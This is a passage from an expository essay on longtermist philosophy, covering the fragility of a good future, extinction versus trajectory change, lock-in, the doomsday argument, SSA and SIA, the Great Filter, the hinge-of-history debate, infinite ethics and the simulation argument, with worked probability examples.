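They also consider the case where each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With N factors, the average product is 1/2^N, which is about 0.03 for five factors. A future better than 99.9% of the others has a value of about 0.48, so the average future achieves only about 6% of that.

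The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society careful enough to treat digital minds well would probably be more careful about other moral questions too. If all five factors always had the same score, the average product would be 1/6, more than five times the average under independence. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, the average future would score half the maximum. As with lists of requirements for surviving AI, a longer list gives a more pessimistic result, so the model illustrates how value could be fragile but doesn't measure how fragile it is.

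Someone could also object that once there are enough happy people, adding more hardly matters, so the common-sense utopia could be close to the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most versions of this view still make a mostly great future hard to achieve. If the value of good things levels off and we count bad things separately, a tiny amount of suffering can cancel much of that value. In one of their models, using one part in 10^22 of all resources for bad things is enough to prevent a mostly great future. They accept that the problem disappears if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. But then adding one happy solar system could take a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, from worthless to nearly ideal.

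### Will people agree on what is good?

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for those arrangements. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether future people would aim for the best future in the same way.

People already agree about a lot, including the value of health and wealth. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of both. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing malaria. If technology could redesign minds, the first might want to create permanent bliss, which the second might regard as barely a life at all. People may also agree now because they have reflected so little, and further reflection could lead them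 far apart even if they start from similar views.

The end of legal slavery and the spread of democracy are some evidence that moral views improve over time, but Forethought considers it weak, because we judge past values by our own and would probably see progress whatever values we had ended up with. Many past improvements also happened because the victims protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and digital minds designed never to complain couldn't either.

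Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and find arguments that no human would think of. Their advice would help most if moral disagreements are mostly about facts, less if people start from different values, and not at all if people ignore it. Forethought thinks the most likely route to a mostly great future is for some people to aim at what is best and to trade with everyone else. For example, someone who cares only about distant galaxies could give up all claims on Earth in exchange for them.

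In his 2022 book, MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to close to 10% because of the arguments about agreement and trade, then settled on 5–10%.

### Two points or seventy-two

MacAskill uses such an estimate to compare preventing extinction with improving the future that follows survival. His model multiplies two numbers:

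expected value of the future = chance of survival × value of the future if we survive

"Survival" here means avoiding both extinction and other outcomes with almost no value, such as a takeover by AI with worthless goals. A future's value is measured on a scale where extinction is 0% and the best feasible future is 100%. A future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

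If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future would then achieve 10% of its full value, the expected value is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. Removing all risk of extinction raises this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Leaving the risk unchanged but achieving the full value of a surviving future raises it from 8% to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk.

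| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from removing the risk | Gain from achieving full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points |

The last row is for someone who thinks a good future is easy to reach, and it reverses the conclusion, so the result depends mainly on the second column. Many people will find 10% too low for a future that most of its inhabitants would love, because it implies that a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitively obvious, and add that we might still be wrong to take the gamble with other people's lives.

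MacAskill also argues that preventing extinction is worth less than it seems. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of extinction and a future worth 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and the future is worth 10%. But if we learn that we have just prevented an extinction, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, so the future we saved is worth only 1.9% on average. Higher risk could also go with a more valuable future. If software can become far more efficient than it is now, AI may be more dangerous, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same computers.

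The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to gain the 72 points. Many people already want to avoid extinction, and a government can stockpile protective equipment on its own. Very few people care how distant galaxies are used, and rules about them would probably need international agreement. Work done now might also be irrelevant by the time the decisions are made, or come too late if superintelligence arrives soon. MacAskill guesses that improving the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable than preventing extinction, meaning that the same effort solves a much smaller share of the problem. He thinks the small number of people working on it roughly cancels this out, and concludes only that the two causes have similar priority.

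Because the problem is so large, even slow progress on it could matter. In MacAskill's main example, removing a tenth of the extinction risk gains 0.2 points, and so does closing about 1/360 of the gap in the value of a surviving future. He points out that reducing the risk of an AI takeover also seemed nearly impossible until years of research and new organisations made it more practical. But researchers on extinction risk can at least tell which direction is better, whereas an attempt to improve the far future could make it worse by spreading a mistaken view of what is good.

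The calculation also leaves out special obligations to people alive now, which MacAskill accepts as a further reason to prevent extinction. And it assumes that the future will be good on average if humanity survives. If suffering weighs so heavily that the average is below zero, preventing extinction lowers the expected value of the future, but improving the futures in which humanity survives is still worthwhile.

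### A future that nobody chose

Even if people agreed about what is good, competition might stop them from achieving it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main precedent is farming, which seems to have made life worse. No one decided that humanity as a whole should farm. Farming spread because farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and took their land.

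Something similar could happen to digital minds. If companies copy the most productive ones and delete the rest, later generations might care about nothing except work. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious because consciousness does not help them compete, leaving a busy economy with nobody to enjoy it. In space, settlers who used every resource to reproduce and claim more territory could gradually crowd out those who used some for anything else.

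Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate states could coordinate well enough to do the same. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its competitors. If competition inevitably takes over when none of these conditions arises, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that none arises. For illustration, if each has a 40% chance of arising, given that the ones before it have not, the chance that none arises is 0.6³, or about 22%. For that to fall below 1%, each would need a chance of nearly 80%. Assadi gives no estimate of his own, but argues that ruling out an evolutionary future requires great confidence in at least one condition.

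The weak point in this argument is its claim of inevitability. Many countries restrict nuclear power even though it could give them an economic advantage, and constitutions and religions last for centuries without obviously being the most competitive ones available. Assadi replies that this freedom to make uncompetitive choices may be temporary. People today have far more wealth than they need to survive, and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate every inefficient custom. If growth and invention eventually stop, competition will have much longer to eliminate those customs.

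An evolutionary future would not necessarily be bad. Assadi defines it by the lack of choice and leaves open whether it would be good. Competition might favour cooperative minds that enjoy their work. But the asymmetry of intentions would give little reason for optimism, because it matters only if intentions shape what happens.

### A future that nobody can change

The opposite danger is lock-in, when values or institutions can no longer change. In the past, death limited how long any ruler's values could last. Assadi explains that AI that can do almost all human work might remove this limit, because such systems need not age, can store exact copies of their goals, and can be reset if those goals drift. These features could protect a dictator's values from competition as effectively as good ones.

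Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes other ways early decisions could last. A small group could gain power over the whole world, the first settlers could claim most of space, or people could design new beings to share their values. MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that events this century will reduce the variance in the future's value (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread) by about a third. He expects most of this reduction to come from something other than extinction or AI taking power from people. Lower variance could mean that a good future has become secure or that a bad one has become permanent.

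Measures against one of these dangers can increase the other. A world government strong enough to stop harmful competition could also impose its own values forever. Many independent states would make a permanent tyranny less likely, but competition would be harder to control. MacAskill would rather aim for "viatopia", a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish and society can still change direction. One way to keep options open is to make commitments explicitly temporary. For example, a 30-year treaty on claims in space could prevent a race for territory without letting the first signatories decide for everyone who came later, though the race could begin again if nobody renewed the treaty.

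## What our place in history and a large universe imply

Some philosophers and physicists think we can learn how long humanity will last from how many people were born before us. Bostrom explains the idea with two urns in *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, an interview on the Mindscape podcast. One urn holds 10 numbered balls and the other a million. A coin toss decides which urn you draw from, and you draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in a million from the large one, so the draw favours the small urn by a Bayes factor of 100,000.

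The doomsday argument treats you as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. Roughly 100 billion people were born before you. Suppose humanity will either die out soon, after 200 billion births in total, or last for millions of years and reach 200 trillion. A random person is 1,000 times less likely to have your exact place in the order of births if the total is 200 trillion. If evidence about wars, asteroids and other risks had led you to put the chance of early extinction at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, your place in that order would then raise the odds to 1,000 to 9, or about 99%.

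More generally, if a lasting civilisation has R times as many people as a short one, the chance of lasting becomes

P(lasting) / (P(lasting) + R × P(short))

If the odds were even at the start, humanity's chance of becoming a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy is 1/(R + 1). R could easily be a billion for such a civilisation, which would make the chance about one in a billion.

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of this argument in the 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. Another physicist, Richard Gott, published a related version in 1993 that counts time instead of people. If we are looking at humanity at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that this moment falls in the middle 95% of that existence. In that case, the time left is between 1/39 and 39 times the time already past, so a species 200,000 years old should last between about 5,000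 and 7.8 million more years.

Gott's reasoning leads to the same formula as the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule. The risk of extinction in the next century by this formula is again about 0.05%, but humanity's chance of lasting another billion years is only 0.02%. The forecast is much gloomier if we count births instead of years, because so many births are recent. Humanity then has an even chance of ending before another 100 billion births, which would take about 770 years at the present rate of around 130 million a year.

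### Are you a random observer?

Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, even though nobody chose you that way. Here the reference class is the set of observers you count yourself among, not a set of past events.

*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* defends SSA with a bet. A hundred people sit in separate closed cubicles, and each guesses the colour of their own cubicle's exterior, knowing that 90 are blue and 10 are red. If everyone reasons as if they were a random occupant and guesses blue, 90 people win, compared with about 50 if everyone tosses a coin.

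Cosmologists also seem to need something like SSA. They measure the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Even if the true average were 3.1 degrees, a few observers in a large enough universe would measure 2.7 because of a local fluctuation. The measurement counts against 3.1 only if we assume that we are probably not among those few.

Bostrom still doubts that the doomsday argument is sound, largely because its result depends on the reference class. If our descendants change so much that they no longer belong in our class, our early birth is no evidence of how many there will be. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, considers this a weak objection, since anyone who learns from frequencies has to choose a reference class. But in the doomsday argument, people can disagree about whether nearly all possible future observers belong in the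 class, and no experience with similar cases can settle that disagreement.

### The self-indication assumption

Another reply is that your existence is evidence. According to the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers in your position exist. A future with 200 trillion people has 1,000 times as many chances for you to exist as one with 200 billion. Before you consider your birth rank, SIA therefore changes the odds of early extinction from 1:9 to 1:9,000. Your early birth then multiplies the odds by 1,000, back to 1:9. The two adjustments cancel for any value of R, much as the evidence from survival cancels the anthropic shadow in Thomas's argument.

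Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, object that SIA has absurd consequences of its own. They imagine physicists with two equally good theories of the universe, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between the theories when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely.

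The physicist Ken Olum, who defends SIA in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally likely beforehand. But he suggests that larger universes may be less likely to begin with. If a stranger promised you $10 million tomorrow in return for $1 today, you would refuse, and you would refuse $10 billion too. Apparently you think larger promises are less likely to be kept, and perhaps we should treat theories of enormous universes the same way.

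Bostrom and Ćirković answer that cosmologists don't penalise theories for making the universe large. They also change the example so that both theories describe a universe of the same size, but observers are a trillion times more common in one of them. If an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of error favours the theory with fewer observers, the philosopher should still believe the other theory at odds of a million to one.

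This is a serious problem for SIA, but SSA has a similar one, since it lets someone predict humanity's end with near certainty without studying any particular danger. In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) thinks SIA is the better of the two and that we should consider siding with the presumptuous philosopher. No experiment has settled the choice, so a forecast that depends on either assumption needs to allow for the other.

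### If there are many civilisations

Carter and Leslie's argument changes if humanity is one civilisation among many and the members of all of them belong in one reference class. You are then R times as likely to find yourself in a given lasting civilisation as in a given short one, because the lasting one has R times as many people. Finding that you live near the start of your civilisation cancels this factor of R, so our chance of lasting equals the fraction of civilisations that last.

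Nobody knows what fraction of civilisations last, but our early position is evidence about it. If most lasted, nearly all observers would live late in the history of a huge civilisation. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* introduced this "universal doomsday" argument and concluded that almost all civilisations are probably short-lived. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) calculated in *Universal Doomsday* that the effect is much milder than in the original argument.

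Let f be the fraction of civilisations that last. For every person in a short civilisation, a lasting one has R people, only one of whom lives in the early period. The chance that a random observer lives early is therefore

1 / (1 + f(R − 1))

If every value of f from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start, our chance of lasting is the average of f, weighted by this expression:

∫ f / (1 + f(R − 1)) df ÷ ∫ 1 / (1 + f(R − 1)) df

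Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The second equals ln R/(R − 1), and the first equals (1 − ln R/(R − 1))/(R − 1). Dividing gives

1/ln R − 1/(R − 1)

The last term is tiny when R is large, so the chance is about 1/ln R. If R is a billion, the chance is about 5%, which is low but about 50 million times higher than in the original argument.

The logarithm appears because being early makes each tenfold range of f about equally likely, down to around 1/R. So f is only as likely to be between 10% and 100% as between 1% and 10%, or between 0.1% and 1%. If R is a billion, there are nine such ranges, and only the highest gives us good prospects.

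The result gets worse if civilisations have to survive several independent threats and we know equally little about each one.

| Threats to survive | Chance of lasting before considering that we are early | Chance afterwards, if R is a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.003% |

People who initially agree on our chances of lasting can disagree greatly once they consider that we are early in history. Gerig and colleagues compare two sets of beliefs about how many threats civilisations face, assuming that half of all civilisations survive each threat. Under their formulas, both sets initially give us roughly a 40% chance of lasting. Considering our early position lowers that chance to between 2% and 3% if a large number of threats was thought extremely unlikely, but to about 4 in a million if it was thought only fairly unlikely, because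 our early position then makes it much more credible that civilisations face dozens of threats.

An even more extreme starting assumption, considered in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012), restores the original argument in full: either all civilisations last or none do. Since other civilisations would then share our fate, their existence doesn't weaken the argument, and a 50% chance of lasting again falls to 1 in R + 1. The 5% therefore depends on thinking that civilisations can have different fates.

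SIA also cancels the universal doomsday argument, as long as the number of civilisations that reach our stage is the same under every hypothesis. Then equally many people live early whatever the value of f, so being one of them is no evidence about f. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagreed among themselves about whether to accept SIA.

### The Great Filter

The number of civilisations that reach our stage may be connected with how many of them last. As far as astronomers can tell, no civilisation has spread across the part of the universe we can see. Hanson (1998) argues in *The Great Filter* that this absence needs explaining. Life on Earth has filled almost every niche it could reach, and a few ambitious members of one civilisation would be enough to start settling other stars. Within a million years, they could have visibly changed their galaxy.

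Hanson lists nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that expands through space, including the first cells, sexual reproduction and tool-using animals. Humanity is at the eighth. None of the billion trillion stars in view seems to have produced life that completed all nine, so at least one step must be extremely unlikely, and Hanson calls the cause of this the Great Filter. If p is the chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours and q is the chance that such a civilisation expands, then p × q is probably no more than about one in a billion trillion. q could be close to 1 if p is that small, but can be at most about one in a million billion if p is one in a million.

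Evidence that past steps were easy is therefore bad news for our future, because it makes it more likely that the filter is still ahead of us. For example, fossils of Martian bacteria that arose independently of life on Earth would suggest that life starts easily.

Hanson also looked for signs that we have already passed hard steps. He imagines someone with one hour to open five locks by trial and error, where each lock takes ten times as long as the one before on average, from 36 seconds to 100 hours. The person will almost never succeed, but when they do, the two hardest locks take about a quarter of an hour each, even though one is ten times harder. Planets where intelligent life has appeared in time should likewise show fairly even gaps between hard steps. The gaps between the major steps on Earth roughly fit this pattern, ranging from about half a billion to 2 billion years. But large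 complex cells appeared when oxygen built up in the air, so their timing may have depended on oxygen rather than on a lucky accident.

How much the silence should worry us depends on how rare we thought life was to begin with. Suppose someone starts with the invented probabilities in the second column below and thinks civilisations like ours are a million times more numerous if life is common than if it is rare.

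| Hypothesis | At the start | After seeing an empty sky | After also applying SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life is very rare, so the filter is behind us | 50% | 91% | 0.001% |
| Life is common, but almost no civilisation expands | 5% | 9% | 99.999% |
| Life is common and many civilisations expand | 45% | 0% | 0% |

The lack of visible alien civilizations alone raises the chance of a Great Filter ahead of us only from 5% to 9%, because we should also expect to see none if life is rare. Applying the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes a filter ahead almost certain.

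Katja Grace made this argument in 2010 in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead*. Her example has three planets and three equally likely places for the filter, only one of which is still ahead of us. Even in this small example, the chance that the filter is ahead rises from one third to three fifths. Hanson, who had used SIA in his own work, accepted her reasoning in a post called *Very Bad News*. SIA had seemed to answer the doomsday argument, but it now appeared to give a separate reason to expect doom.

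Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which some civilisations expand between galaxies at a steady speed. If few civilisations expand, many like ours can arise before an older one takes over their part of space. SIA favours worlds with many civilisations like ours, so it favours low values of q, the chance that a civilisation like ours expands. If we are extremely unsure how often civilisations like ours arise, we should divide the starting probability of each value of q by q, then rescale the results to total 100%. Someone who thought q was equally likely to be 50% or 5% should now favour 5% by ten to one, and their estimate of humanity's chance of expanding should fall from 27.5% to about 9%.

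SSA requires nearly the same adjustment when there are many civilisations, since the universal doomsday argument also divides the starting probability of each f by roughly f. SSA requires it because lasting civilisations would contain most of the observers, which would make it surprising that we live early, whereas SIA requires it because expanding civilisations would leave less room for observers like us. Switching from SSA to SIA therefore doesn't necessarily avoid pessimism.

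A civilisation could also fail to expand because it prefers to stay at home, which would be harmless. But Olson and Ord show that the same division applies separately to each independent hurdle that all civilisations face, including surviving their own technology. We would have to become more pessimistic about surviving as well as about wanting to expand. Finding no sign of other civilisations, even after a thorough search, doesn't reverse this part of the adjustment. Only our own successful expansion would, and by then we would no longer need the forecast.

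The same model makes a prediction about travel speed that engineers can test. SIA also favours slow travel, because slow civilisations leave more of space empty. To adjust for this, Olson and Ord divide the probability of each top speed by the cube of that speed. If top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light seemed equally likely before this adjustment, the slower one should seem 99.9% likely after it. They therefore expect Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes at 20% of the speed of light, to run into unexpected difficulties. If very fast spacecraft prove practical, that will also count against their forecast for human survival. The test is not clear-cut, because a complete search that found no expanding civilisation would cancel the prediction about speed, and they leave open how much of such a search existing telescopes have already done.

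The simplest reply to Grace is to reject SIA. Someone who thinks the presumptuous philosopher is foolish has the same reason to ignore a 99.999% forecast that comes from counting hypothetical observers. Someone who accepts SIA can reply that observers like us could also exist in computer simulations, which would change the count.

### The most influential time in history

Claims that this century will decide the whole future face a related objection. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tests a stronger claim, that our civilisation will one day settle other stars and that we are among the most influential people who will ever live in it. He defines a person's influence as how much good they can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them.

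If 100 trillion people are still to come, SSA gives a 1 in 100 million chance that we are among the million most influential. Raising that to 10% would take a Bayes factor of more than 10 million, whereas a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives about 3. The arguments for our special importance are mostly informal, and MacAskill doubts they can be millions of times stronger than a good trial. SIA doesn't raise the chance, because it affects how many people we should expect to exist, not which of them have the most influence.

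He also finds the claim "fishy". If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, you should suspect that they never shuffled it. If you conclude that you live at the most important moment ever, you should likewise suspect your reasoning, since people easily overrate the events around them. More than 2,000 years ago, the adviser Li Si urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

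MacAskill adds that influence has tended to grow with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches and werewolves and could do nothing about an asteroid. People in future centuries will probably know much more than we do, so they may be able to do more good with the same money.

But our time is unusual in observable ways. Everyone still lives on one planet, and the economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. After 10,000 years of even 2% annual growth, the economy would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill accepts that these facts make it fairly plausible that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years, but he doesn't think the facts single out our own generation. His case for the longer window rests partly on evidence that growth was already slowing, so it would be weaker if AI greatly sped up research.

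Most of the improbability of living in the decisive period also comes from living early, which we already know we do. Somewhat less than a tenth of all the people ever born are alive today. If the decisive period comes near the start of a long history, someone born near the start should not be very surprised to be in it. We have good reasons to expect it to come early, because one disaster could kill everyone on a single planet but not everyone in a civilisation spread across thousands of stars.

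Treating our century as typical could also make us more worried. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.1% in this century and in every later one. Humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting a million. Someone who starts from the present risk, rather than assuming a vast future, would conclude that the future is short.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill makes survival part of the claim, whereas Parfit thought our time mattered because survival was in doubt. Allowing for extinction makes the starting probability much higher. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last. If they are, the million most influential people from now on are about 1 in 7,700 of us. The starting probability is therefore at least 10% of 1 in 7,700, or 1 in 77,000, however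 many people might live if humanity survives. Reaching 10% now takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600, still a lot but more than a thousand times smaller than before.

Mogensen also sees a tension in the argument from growing influence. The argument implies that we are more influential than everyone before us, which SSA also makes unlikely. Earlier people shaped everything that followed, so they can count as less influential only because MacAskill sets aside what they could achieve by investing. Mogensen finds the line between spending and investing unclear, because someone who spreads a religion for its distant effects could be doing either.

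In a 2019 paper, Mogensen draws a darker conclusion from our apparent importance. Suppose 10 billion people live through a dangerous period in which they can affect humanity's survival, and nobody else has as much influence. They are a tenth of all people if history ends at 100 billion births, but only one in 10,000 if it reaches 100 trillion. Someone who gave extinction a 5% chance should raise that to 98% on discovering that they belong to this group. Mogensen argues that this version of the doomsday argument works even if the original fails. It seems less convincing for someone who already knew both when they were born and which generation would have this influence, because they have nothing left to discover. Mogensen's way of avoiding the conclusion is to become much less confident that we can affect the long-run future at all.

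These arguments are a reason to doubt claims that one decade or one invention will settle everything, but they cannot rule them out. MacAskill himself estimated in 2025 that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, which is a great deal of influence for one century. More specific claims need more evidence, so showing that the next few centuries are unusually important takes much less evidence than showing that people alive today matter more than everyone who comes after them.

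### What other civilisations would change

A big world is a universe, or set of universes, large enough to contain many civilisations like ours. Cosmologists don't know whether we live in one. If we do, some civilisations will probably flourish whatever happens on Earth. For example, if a million civilisations have reached our stage and 5% of them last, about 50,000 others will survive even if ours dies out.

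That is a comfort to someone who mainly wants good things to exist somewhere. Such a person might dread a universe in which nobody ever again makes music or understands physics, but in a big world human extinction would not cause that. Parfit relied on the opposite assumption when he said in a 2015 talk that this may be the most critical part of the history of the universe. He thought it fairly likely that the part we can observe contains no other intelligent beings.

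A large universe is no comfort to someone who thinks each civilisation's fate counts. People whose town burns down lose just as much whether there are 50,000 other towns or none. If a flourishing human future would contain a trillion happy lives, losing that future means losing a trillion happy lives, however many exist elsewhere. Our share of everything good may be only 0.002%, but it is the only part we can affect. A large universe would also contain civilisations full of suffering, so anyone who takes comfort in the distant successes should be troubled by the distant horrors.

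An intermediate view between these two attitudes is that extra happy lives matter less the more of them there are. If we count lives across the whole universe, a large universe makes our own success less important, though not worthless. If we count them within each civilisation separately, other civilisations make no difference to what is at stake here.

Infinite worlds raise a deeper problem, because even someone who wants to add everything up cannot do so. Suppose a universe contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, whose lives are equally good and bad. Counting one miserable person for each happy one keeps the running total close to zero. Counting two happy people for each miserable one makes the total grow forever, though this order also counts everyone eventually. Neither order is more correct than the other. Adding a trillion happy lives to infinitely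 many also doesn't make their number any larger, so a simple total gives no reason to save our civilisation or any individual.

SSA and SIA run into the same problem in an infinite universe. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* gives the example of a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed by random fluctuations in nearly empty space. Infinitely many living creatures on planets and infinitely many Boltzmann brains could have exactly your experience, so counting them cannot tell you which you are more likely to be. Gerig and colleagues assume either that the universe is finite or that the problem has been solved, because otherwise the fraction of civilisations that last has no definite meaning.

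One proposed solution is to add up the value inside a sphere and track how the total changes as the sphere grows. This gives sensible answers in many cases, but it makes the result depend on where people are. Moving happy planets further apart would lower the value in each region even if nobody's life got worse. Carlsmith concludes that infinities undermine the hope for a simple utilitarian theory and weaken some of the intuitions behind prioritizing the long-term future.

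Comparing two worlds place by place works better for the decisions people face. If the worlds differ only in whether humanity flourishes or dies out, we can ignore everything they share and look only at the difference, which is finite if our influence is finite. The method fails if an action affects infinitely many places, with gains in some and losses in others, because we again have to decide what order to count them in.

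## What follows if we are simulated or not alone

Reasoning from the number of observers gives different results if many observers live inside computers. In a 2003 paper, *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom considered a civilisation that had developed nearly every technology physics allows, a stage he calls technological maturity. Its computers could simulate its own past in detail, including the minds of the people who lived then. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene conservatively estimates that one such computer could simulate all of human history a million times every second.

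Bostrom concludes that at least one of these claims must be true:

- Almost no civilisation like ours reaches technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilisation runs many simulations of people like us.
- We almost certainly live in a simulation.

His argument shows what else people have to believe if they reject the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a simulation. It does not establish that the hypothesis is true.

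Let f be the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, g the fraction of mature civilisations that run such simulations, and n the average number of simulated histories that each of those runs. If a simulated history contains as many people like us as a real one, the fraction of such people who are simulated is

f × g × n / (f × g × n + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in 1,000 matures (f), one in 100 of those runs simulations (g), and each of these runs a billion (n). Then f × g × n is 10,000, and 99.99% of people like us are simulated. With the same n, the fraction would fall to half only if f × g were one in a billion. Since n could be enormous, simulated people vastly outnumber real ones unless f or g is tiny.

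The argument assumes that a computer can produce a conscious mind, which most philosophers of mind accept. It also assumes that if people cannot tell whether they are simulated, their confidence that they are should match the fraction of such people who are. Bostrom originally suggested dividing our confidence roughly equally between the three claims. According to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, he has also put the chance that we live in a simulation at about 20%, and the philosopher David Chalmers puts it at about 25%.

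### What the argument implies about doom

Someone who is sure that mature civilisations would run simulations and that our world is real has to conclude that civilisations like ours almost always fail to mature, whether by dying out or by stagnating forever. We would then need a special reason to expect better for ourselves. Even someone who takes the simulation hypothesis seriously should worry more about failure after ruling out a lack of interest in simulations. If failure, lack of interest and simulation each started with a probability of one third, ruling out lack of interest would raise the other two to one half each.

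Elon Musk said in 2016 that we should hope we are in a simulation, because the alternative is that something may be about to end civilisation. The argument has some merit, because if we live in a simulation, at least one civilisation became powerful enough to build it without destroying itself first. But that civilisation's success would not guarantee that our own world survives.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that we live in a simulation. Suppose also that our chance of a long future is 70% if our world is real and 5% if it is simulated, because most simulators would stop the program early. Our overall chance is then

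0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 5% = 50.5%

All of these inputs are invented, and they are not independent. Only lasting civilisations can run simulations, so anyone who comes to think real civilisations are more likely to last should also think it more likely that we are in a simulation. The table shows the effect if each lasting civilisation runs an average of about 0.6 simulated histories like ours, which produces the 30% above, and if each runs an average of 100.

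| Real civilisations that last | Our chance of a long future with 0.6 simulations each | Our chance of a long future with 100 simulations each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 60% | 5.9% |

If simulations are rare, assuming that more real civilisations last still raises our own chance of a long future, though less than we might expect. Raising the share that last from 70% to 90% adds about 9 percentage points. It would add 14 if the chance that we are simulated stayed at 30%, but that chance rises too. If simulations are common, a higher share makes almost no difference. Even if every real civilisation lasted, we would almost certainly be in a simulation, and our chance of a long future would be just under 6%. Nearly all of that comes from the guess that a simulated world has a 5% chance of lasting.

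### How likely is it that we are simulated?

Bostrom's reasoning leads to the simulation hypothesis only if simulated people outnumber real ones, and evidence for that is hard to get. Someone in a simulation has never seen the world outside, where the physics, computers and history might be different. If we use what we know about computers to argue that we are simulated, our conclusion casts doubt on that knowledge.

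*Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) avoids this problem by first supposing that our world is real. In that case our evidence is reliable, and we can use it to estimate how many simulated people to expect for each real person in a world like ours. Thomas proves that, if we again match our confidence to frequency, the odds that we are simulated are at least as high as that expected number.

For example, suppose that if our world is real, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each real one. The expected number of simulated people per real person is then 10. Being real gets a weight of 9 in the world without simulations and 1 in the world with them. Being simulated gets a weight of 100, because there are 100 simulated people for each real one in the world with simulations. The odds that we are simulated are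 therefore 100 to 10, or a probability of about 91%. Using 91% instead of 30% in the earlier calculation would lower our chance of a long future from about 50% to 11%.

A sceptic can accept the theorem and still reject the 91%. Thomas's 10% is the chance of simulations if our world is real. The sceptic can instead give a 10% chance to simulations existing at all, whether or not we are in one. Dividing that 10% between simulated and real people in the ratio 100 to 1 gives only a 9.9% chance that we are simulated. But the sceptic must then hold the odd belief that, if our world is real, the chance of our descendants running these simulations is only about 0.1%, even if ordinary forecasting suggests 10%.

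But Thomas's approach can also give strange results. Suppose forecasters give humanity a one in a billion chance of ever running simulations, but expect a trillion simulated people for each real one if it does. The expected number of simulated people per real person is 1,000, so we would have to be 99.9% sure that we are simulated, even though the only simulations we have any evidence about will almost certainly never exist. The self-indication assumption has the same consequence, and people who distrust that result will probably distrust it in Thomas's approach too. Both sides' answers have drawbacks, so forecasters who use 91% or 10% should state which starting point they adopt.

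Thomas discusses another difficulty. Our universe seems to be more than 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless. Few simulated worlds would really be like that, because simulators could save a great deal of computing power by faking the distant parts. So if we know that our universe is vast and empty, we have strong evidence that it is not simulated. Thomas tentatively replies that we may know only that it looks vast and empty, which would also be true in a good simulation.

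### Shutdown

A simulated world could end because its simulators lose interest or run out of money. Greene's more specific worry is that we might start running simulations of our own. The computer that runs our world would have to run those simulations too, and any simulations inside them. Programmers today usually stop a program that uses too many resources.

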